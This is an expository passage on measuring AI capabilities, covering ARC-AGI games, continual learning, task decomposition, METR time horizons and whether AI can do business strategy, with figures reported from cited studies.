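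It seems most reasonable to count learning from a prompt as real but temporary. Some people would not call it learning, because the model doesn't retain it or because they think the model only recombines what it learned from trillions of words. Both objections apply to people to some extent. Someone who learns a card game on holiday relies on decades of experience with rules and turns, and may have forgotten the game by Christmas, but we would still say that he learned it. It then seems most reasonable to ask how new a task the model can cope with. If it can cope with entirely unfamiliar tasks, its large training set resembles a long education, and sample efficiency should be measured by how much experience the trained model needs for the next task.

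### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Intelligence, he argued, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical detail, his measure for one task is

skill reached × difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is a weighted average over a range of tasks. "Difficulty of generalizing" means how far the test differs from what the learner has already met. If a person and a program play chess equally well, but the person has played a thousand games and the program ten million, the person has shown more intelligence. Innate knowledge goes into the denominator too, so Chollet's definition charges humans for what evolution gave them.

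Nobody can calculate the full formula, because there is no practical way to measure everything a person or a model already knows. Chollet instead designed puzzles that keep the denominator small. In ARC-AGI-1, which he released with the paper, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

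The definition leaves out the level of skill a system reaches, which is important for the singularity. An AI that is excellent at AI research could start an intelligence explosion whether it acquired the skill efficiently or through a vast amount of practice. Efficiency becomes important when the research reaches problems that the AI's training did not cover.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Practice probably explains part of these scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code. A company can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026)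 reports that even a very small network with specialized training, with only 75 million weights, solved about 76 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after just over four hours of training and testing on one chip, though it managed only about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games that come without instructions. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and has to discover what these do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They kept 110 of the games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

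A machine scores higher when it needs fewer actions. If a typical successful human takes h actions on a level and the machine takes a, the machine's score for that level is (h/a)², capped slightly above the human standard. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Thinking between moves does not count as an action, so the score measures how much experience the machine needs, not how much computation it uses.

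The human standard comes from 458 members of the public, whom the foundation tested in San Francisco with one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the games "100% solvable by humans", which means that at least two people completed each one. But in the published results for the 25 public games, players completed the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent), and the private games are harder. The standard for each level is the median among those who completed it, so the people who got stuck do not lower it. A score of 100 percent is therefore well above what an ordinary person would achieve.

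At the launch, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their games to find out why. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often saw what a single action did without working out the rules of the whole game, or mistook the game for one they already knew.

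The scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on private games, using the December figures that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
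| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard set-up, the model decides what to write down for its next turn. With the maker's features, software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The scores in the two set-ups differ by 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly 48 for Gemini. The effect had already appeared in the summer, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, with two additional settings, beat Claude Opus 5. Chollet accepted such settings as long as they are general features any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

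ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing far more actions than people even after they learned to win. The model invented a compact notation for each game to keep track of objects, rules and plans. However, the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for winning.

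This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat patterns from their training. For the skill that the games measure, the best machines no longer need more practice than people do, but this does not prove that they learn as efficiently as people in general. The games are small, always respond to the same action in the same way, and have definite goals. AI companies may also have trained their models on many other unfamiliar games, which would increase the experience in Chollet's denominator, although most human testers had presumably played video games too.

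### The recruit who never settles in

All those models learned each game with fixed weights. Continual learning, or lasting improvement through use, is still largely missing from AI products, and several sceptics regard this as the main difference between machines and people. Riemer and Peter point out that a model's weights are fixed, so it does not change as a result of the work it does. Bostrom told *Business Insider*, as quoted in The Week, that using current AI is like working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit, but it is "always their first day at the job".

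A good employee learns which customers complain, which colleague knows the old software and which rules nobody follows. Much of this is never written down. If an AI loses it after every conversation, someone has to explain it again or the AI has to work without it.

A model can keep what it learns by writing notes to a file, which software adds to its prompt the next time. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how well this can work within a single game. An approach by Alexis Fox and colleagues, which won the 2026 ARC Prize for papers, gives the model a complete record of what it saw and did and lets it search the record with code. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. This raised the score on the public games to 99 percent without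 changing any weights. However, when a game went badly, their system replayed it with a stronger model and kept the better score, whereas human testers had only one try.

Notes seem less useful for physical skills. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated robot. Each model had five practice runs at a task and could save instructions for itself before it faced new rooms and lighting. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without touching the packages, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in a rack in 90 trials. They had trouble grasping objects. The software connecting the model to the robot may be part of the problem, because in another experiment the same model stood bottles upright in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all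 ten with better ones.

Henry Molaison, an American, lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953. Over several days he got better at tracing a star in a mirror, though each day he believed he had never done it before. His case shows that a person can learn a skill without remembering the practice. A model with a notes file is in the opposite position, because it has a record of the practice but its weights are the same as before.

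Developers can also give models longer contexts, which let them consider more text at once. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, fewer than a child in a talkative family hears in six weeks. Years of work would fit in a context of that size only as a summary, which can leave out a detail that later matters.

Frequent retraining does change the weights. The gap between Anthropic's leading models had fallen to 73 days by 2026, so a lesson from one model's work can reach its successor within months. But the company decides what goes into the training, and most of what an AI learns in a particular office will never be included.

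Updating a model's weights continuously is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new things damages existing knowledge. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. After they taught a model new facts by adjusting all its weights, its score on an older set of general questions fell by 89 percent. When they changed only the few parts of a special memory layer most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as much and the score fell by 11 percent. Even so, a model that lost 11 percent with every batch of new facts would soon become too unreliable for most jobs.

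By 2026 some systems were learning between games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent from May 2026 that kept its updated weights from one game to the next and scored 63.1 percent on the public games. At the time, leading models still scored below 1 percent on the private games. Zeng and colleagues later achieved a much higher score with fixed weights, so these games evidently do not require continual learning. People take about twenty minutes at most to play them. A better test of continual learning would last for months and reward knowledge that nobody thought to write down.

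Bostrom's comparison is accurate about the weights but too pessimistic about models that have good records to work from, which are more like a recruit who gets excellent handover notes each morning. An intelligence explosion also does not require continual learning. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic happened while the models still had fixed weights, because the company can build the results of one generation's research into the next.

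### Learning shared between copies

Identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn by directly exchanging changes to their weights. People cannot share learning this way because each brain is wired differently. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital minds may be a better form of intelligence than biological ones because of this ability.

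AI companies already train models in this way. Thousands of chips run copies of the same network, and each copy processes different text. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, the computers average the changes, and all the copies apply the average. The copies stay identical, and each learns from text that only one of them processed. Hinton compares this to a group of 10,000 people in which everyone automatically knows whatever one of them learns.

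People have to pass on what they know through language, which is slow. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, according to research on 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019). The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights, and at 16 bits each, reading them out at that rate would take about 3,000 years without a break. This comparison exaggerates the machine's advantage, because many of those bits carry little useful knowledge and a good sentence can convey an idea that took years to find. But a human expert needs years to train a successor, who will know only part of what the expert knew, while copying a trained model takes minutes.

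Hinton also suggests why brains need less data. A person has around 100 trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds, so the brain has many connections but little experience. Qwen3 has the opposite balance, with about 150 tokens of training text per weight. He suggests that brains and language models have therefore solved different problems. Brains learn as much as possible from each experience, while training on text stores a great deal of knowledge in relatively few connections. If so, poor sample efficiency in training may matter little for machines as long as data are plentiful and every copy can use what was learned in one round of training.

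At present this sharing happens mainly during training. Once a model is in use, its copies work for millions of people without changing their shared weights, so what one copy discovers does not quickly reach the others. Copies can share notes, but customers rarely want their private information in a common file. A practical method of continual learning could remove the technical part of this barrier, and thousands of copies could then gain years of combined work experience in a day. They would also share their mistakes. A doctor can notice another doctor's bad habit, but copies that receive the same faulty update will all have the same fault.

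## Breaking large tasks into smaller ones

Task decomposition means splitting a large task into smaller ones that can be done and checked separately. Any mind with limited memory that sometimes makes mistakes needs it, because a large task has more details than the mind can keep in view and more chances to go wrong. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, and a project lasting weeks can produce more text than fits in a language model's context. An intelligence explosion requires AI to complete research projects that take people weeks or months, so it depends partly on how well machines can divide long tasks.

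### Simon's watchmakers

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to explain why it helps to break a large task into smaller ones. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and when a watchmaker answers, whatever he is assembling falls to pieces. Tempus adds the parts one by one, so with each call he loses the whole unfinished watch. Hora first makes subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. Finished subassemblies hold together, so a call undoes only the few pieces he is joining.

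Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted by a call each time he adds a piece. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without interruption, and the chance of this is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Hora needs only ten uninterrupted additions at a time, which he manages on 90 percent of his attempts. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies (100 small, ten larger and the watch itself), so he makes at least 1,110 additions, while Tempus could in principle make 1,000.

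Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. His estimate compares the work that each man loses in an interruption, which understates how much Hora does in total. If q is the chance of adding a piece without interruption, completing n additions in a row takes on average

(1/qⁿ − 1) / (1 − q) additions

This gives Tempus about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to 2,000, which is still far more than Simon's point requires.

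Hora's method works because one subassembly does not affect another. If the shape of one depended on the shape of the next, he would sometimes have to take finished work apart. Simon thought most complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that parts of the same subsystem affect one another strongly and parts of different subsystems only weakly. Hora also knows in advance where to divide the watch, and working this out is often the hardest part of a real project.

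### How people choose subgoals

Good subgoals reduce the planning a task requires. If a traveller has three choices at each of ten steps, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes. If the traveller first chooses a halfway point, there are only 3^5 routes to consider to it and 3^5 from it, or 486 in all. But a badly chosen halfway point may force a detour.

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Carlos Correa and colleagues proposed that people balance these two effects. In their model, the value of a subgoal is the quality of the plan it leads to, minus the computation needed to work out that plan. They calculated the best subgoals under this model for all 11,117 distinct ways to connect eight points into a network. They then had 806 people navigate 30 of these networks and asked which points they would use as subgoals. The model fitted people's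 choices better than two rival theories of ideal decomposition did.

People's choices best matched a simple rule, which was to pick a point that lies on many of the shortest routes between other points. For example, suppose two groups of three points have links inside each group but are connected only through a seventh point. The six outer points form 15 pairs, and in nine of these the shortest route runs through the seventh point, which makes it the natural subgoal. In the model, such points save a lot of planning and rarely cause a detour, which helps explain why the rule works.

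These networks were small, and the participants could learn them in full. A researcher who sets intermediate goals has no complete map and may not know which results lead to the answer.

### Plans, helpers and checks

A coding agent usually starts a large job by writing a plan, often just a checklist. The list stays in its prompt or in a file, so the agent can find its place after hours of work. For bigger jobs, a lead agent writes separate instructions for several subtasks and starts another copy of the model on each. Every copy begins with an almost empty context and returns a short report, so the lead agent doesn't have to read all the details.

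In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with helper agents did 90 percent better than a single agent on an internal test of research questions, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The company considered the method a poor fit for work whose parts depend heavily on one another, and thought most programming had fewer subtasks that agents could do in parallel than research did.

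Splitting a task does not remove errors. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps correctly. Checking each step raises this probability a great deal.

| How the agent does the 100 steps | Errors left per step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1% | 37% |
| A check catches nine errors in ten, and the agent tries again | 0.1% | 90% |
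| Three independent attempts at each step, and the majority wins | 0.03% | 97% |
| Three attempts that all make the same mistakes | 1% | 37% |

The timing of checks also matters. With a perfect check after every step, the agent needs 101 steps on average, compared with 273 if the only check is at the end and it has to repeat the whole job until it succeeds. Hora's advantage over Tempus is a larger case of the same effect.

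The last row of the table describes a real danger for AI, because copies of one model tend to share the same faults. A different kind of check, such as running the program or using a proof checker, avoids this problem, but many kinds of work have no such check.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle breaks down perfectly into smaller versions of itself. To move n disks, the player moves the smaller n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so a stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

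In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models were ahead on harder ones, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always failed with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves.

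Many people took this as proof that such models cannot reason. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper he wrote with Claude partly as a joke, and later admitted that it contained mistakes. He made three objections:

- The longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, and some models stated that they were cutting the list short.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed.
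- When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, models succeeded with 15 disks.

The second objection is correct and invalidates part of the evidence, but the first explains only some of the failures. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed, but the solution for ten disks would fit easily. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models give the moves a few at a time. The models still struggled at around eight disks, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when given only solvable puzzles.

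The third objection shows that the models knew how to break the problem down. They could not carry out the method unaided for hundreds of moves without a mistake, and few people could. Apple's experiment therefore found a real weakness, but it is poor evidence that the models could not reason.

### A million moves without an error

Five months later, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that does not write out long reasoning before answering. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the position of the disks, the previous move and a simple rule for choosing the next move, and the model returned its move and the new position.

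The model made a mistake on about 0.2 percent of moves, so on its own it would have gone wrong after roughly 500. The researchers therefore put every move to a vote and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead. They also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often contained errors. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and the votes are independent, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is at least

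1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 0.998 and k is 2, about four errors would remain in a million moves. When k is 3, the chance of finishing without any error rises to about 99 percent, because each extra vote makes an error on any given move about 500 times less likely.

The model only followed a rule for one step at a time, almost always correctly. People wrote the rule, divided the task and designed the voting, and ordinary software kept track of the position. The experiment shows that an unreliable model can complete a long chain of steps if the system around it is good enough. It provides little evidence about whether a model could divide the task itself. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide, because the next move depends only on the present position and the last move.

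### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do long tasks is METR's time horizon, which uses human working time as its unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that two hours and eight hours average to four. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

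p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8. Both horizons measure the time a person would take, and the agent itself usually takes several times less.

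METR does not count a task as long if it splits trivially into shorter ones, so its time horizons measure progress on work that is hard to divide. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

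METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these figures, with the range in which the true value probably lies:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

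From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. The figures are much less certain for models newer than those in the table. Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

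The main cause is a shortage of tasks that the newest models cannot do. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Without enough failures, nobody can tell where a model's limit is. Longer tasks are expensive to make, since timing one person on a 100-hour task means paying an expert for two and a half weeks.

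METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's summary of the update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding. Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours estimates a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best public models, but he extrapolates this from an index of general capability rather than measuring it directly.

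The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between one person and another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

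A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A model that progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks would seem to have improved suddenly.

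### A constant chance of failure

Ord offered a simple explanation of these curves in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Errors compound over minutes here, just as they do over steps. This implies that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. An agent that succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks could do only nine-minute tasks with 99 percent reliability. Halving the failure rate doubles every horizon. A failure rate of zero makes every horizon infinite, but only because of the choice of scale.

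Ord's model fitted METR's early results fairly well, given that it has only one adjustable number. METR initially estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes. From that, Ord's formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's own estimate of 15 minutes.

Task length predicts success less well on individual tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, when the model's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If only length mattered, GPT-5 would have a 40 to 63 percent chance of success on each task, and its six attempts would all succeed or all fail on less than a tenth of the tasks. In fact, all six succeeded on about a third of the tasks and all six failed on another third. Most of the difference between success and failure therefore came from the kind of task rather than bad luck along the way, so trying again would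 not help with tasks that the agent never gets right.

Records of real work also suggest that agents do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. If typical tasks in these groups take three and six hours, a constant failure rate that gives 46 percent success for the first group would give only 21 percent for the second, compared with the estimated 35 percent. A formula like Ord's is still a useful warning that a 50 percent horizon greatly overstates what an agent can do reliably.

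### Tangled work

Some work is hard to divide into independent parts. Robin Hanson argues in *A Tangled Task Future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the economy is a network of tasks, many of which people have to coordinate in detail with other tasks. He calls a task "tangled" if it lies in a densely connected part of this network. Companies already group tangled tasks together, because coordination is easiest inside one person's head, harder within a team and harder still between divisions. People automate the least tangled tasks first.

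If ten subtasks all affect one another, there are 45 pairs to keep consistent. Changing one subtask may spoil work that seemed finished, and checking each piece separately won't reveal the problem. An agent that runs a shop constantly faces this difficulty because its prices, stock and cash depend on one another.

Hanson lists judging quality, making decisions and developing strategies among the more tangled tasks, and monitoring and using computers among the less tangled. OpenAI's figures partly support this. Its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent that involved launching them, and 25 percent that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR's newest tests also fit Hanson's list. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. But Hanson also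 puts handling objects among the less tangled tasks, and machines remain bad at that, so other things besides tangling must also make work hard to automate.

He thinks that descendants of human minds, perhaps running on computers, may stay competitive for a very long time, because the brain combines a wide range of mental tools better than almost any software does, and because much of the world's equipment and law has grown up around human minds. The second advantage looks weaker now, because language models can read the same documents and use many of the same tools as people. His first argument concerns software that people write line by line. Neural networks are made by a different process, and he left open what software made in other ways might do.

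METR's tasks leave out much of this tangling. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few limit resources or punish mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since the same models have also improved on real research tasks, but these differences are a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job an employer could give to an AI.

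Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gives tasks 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to the material, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the extrapolated tasks are still three to four times longer.

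### Tests on whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game design, video and data analysis. The freelancers who originally did the projects took about 29 hours on average and earned about $630. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best agent at launch, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects.

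In some of the failures, the parts of a project did not match, as when a house looked different from one drawing to the next. Poor quality and missing pieces were more common, and some agents delivered files that would not open. Better skills at individual steps would fix many of these faults, even if the agents got no better at breaking tasks into smaller ones.

Those agents are now more than a year old, but newer models also fall short on whole tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

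An agent can do most parts of a job well and still score poorly on the whole job. If a project has 20 independent parts and a client rejects it when any part is bad, an agent that does each part well 90 percent of the time will satisfy only 12 percent of clients. If it does each part well 95 percent of the time, it will satisfy 36 percent, and at 99 percent it will satisfy 82 percent. A small improvement in each part can therefore turn a poor score into a good one. An agent with a low score may also save a great deal of time for someone who can find and fix the bad parts. At OpenAI, people still do that work, and the speed of research there depends partly on how quickly they can do it.

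## Strategy and running a business

Someone has to decide what a project should achieve before anyone can split it into parts. In a game, the rules set the goal, and machines overtook people at many strategy games long ago. But whoever starts or runs a business has to choose its aims, commit money without knowing whether it will pay off, and live with the results.

### Strategy in games

A chess program chooses its moves by searching ahead. Suppose it has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between a position worth 5 points to the program and one worth −3. After the second, the opponent's choices are worth 2 and 1. A good opponent would answer the first move with the −3, so the program should play the second, which guarantees at least 1. The program works backwards in this way from positions many moves ahead. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched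 about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

This method worked poorly for Go, which has far more possible moves and for which nobody could write a good formula for judging a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, used neural networks that had learned partly from human games. In 2017, its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then tries them out and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's results and its estimates closer to the actual outcomes of games. The improved network then guides later searches better. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the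 leading conventional program after about four hours of training on thousands of chips. This was a feedback loop, but its designers fixed the learning procedure in advance, and the gains eventually levelled off.

Poker adds hidden cards, so a player who always does the same thing with the same hand reveals information about it. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 in the last round. The opponent has to pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If one such bet in three is a bluff, calling and folding are equally good on average, so the opponent cannot exploit the bluffing. Poker programs find such mixtures of bluffs and real bets by playing against themselves. They work out how much each alternative would have won and choose the profitable ones more often. In 2019 one of these programs, Pluribus, beat top professionals at six-player poker.

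In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and are free to break their promises. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 anonymous online games in 2022 and scored more than twice the human average. Cicero had to learn from records of human games as well as from self-play, because copies of a program that play only each other can settle on habits that human partners do not share.

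People can learn some of the strategies that machines discover. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that were missing from human play. They kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices and then attempted new positions, on which all four did better. The study had few players and no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The result is still evidence against the view that superhuman strategy must be incomprehensible. However, the study favoured concepts that are easy to teach, so AlphaZero may use others that no grandmaster could learn.

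### Believing something before the evidence supports it

AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly. Nobody can reproduce a market that way, and a company cannot launch the same product a million times in a real one, where customers and rivals react to what it does.

The strategy researchers Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that the difference goes deeper than a lack of practice. They think AI by construction follows the common principle that a belief should be only as strong as the evidence for it, because a language model learns from the patterns in past text. But new knowledge often begins when someone believes something that the evidence does not yet support, which they call a data-belief asymmetry. That person develops the belief into a theory of cause and effect, then uses the theory to design an experiment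 that produces new data. In their view, valuable business strategies begin this way too. If every company used the same prediction machine, they would all reach the same conclusions, and none would gain an advantage.

The main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin was just as dismissive. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. That year the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Wilbur Wright had described himself in 1899 as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They studied how birds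 angle their wings in a turn, then built a wind tunnel to measure how different wing shapes performed. Their data showed that Lilienthal had overestimated lift.

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so they think the model would have called Galileo deluded.

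The example of flight proves less than it seems. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that such beliefs are hard to tell from delusions in advance. Many inventors believed just as firmly in machines that never flew. The Wrights also did not need to defy the evidence. Suppose an attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and success would be worth 1,000 times the cost. The expected return is ten times the cost, so someone who expects to fail should still try if they can afford the loss. A machine can do that calculation, but thinking of a good experiment and estimating its chances are much harder, and Felin and Holweg are right that this takes a theory of what causes what.

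### Replies to Felin and Holweg

Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues debated the argument in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026). Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan replied that people, too, learn only from past experience. He thinks machines can find new strategies by searching enormous numbers of combinations, or by having several agents criticize one another's plans. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School pointed out that the Wright brothers built on thirty years of earlier research, and that most innovation combines existing ideas. He also thinks the fair comparison is with human experts, who rarely use pure causal logic.

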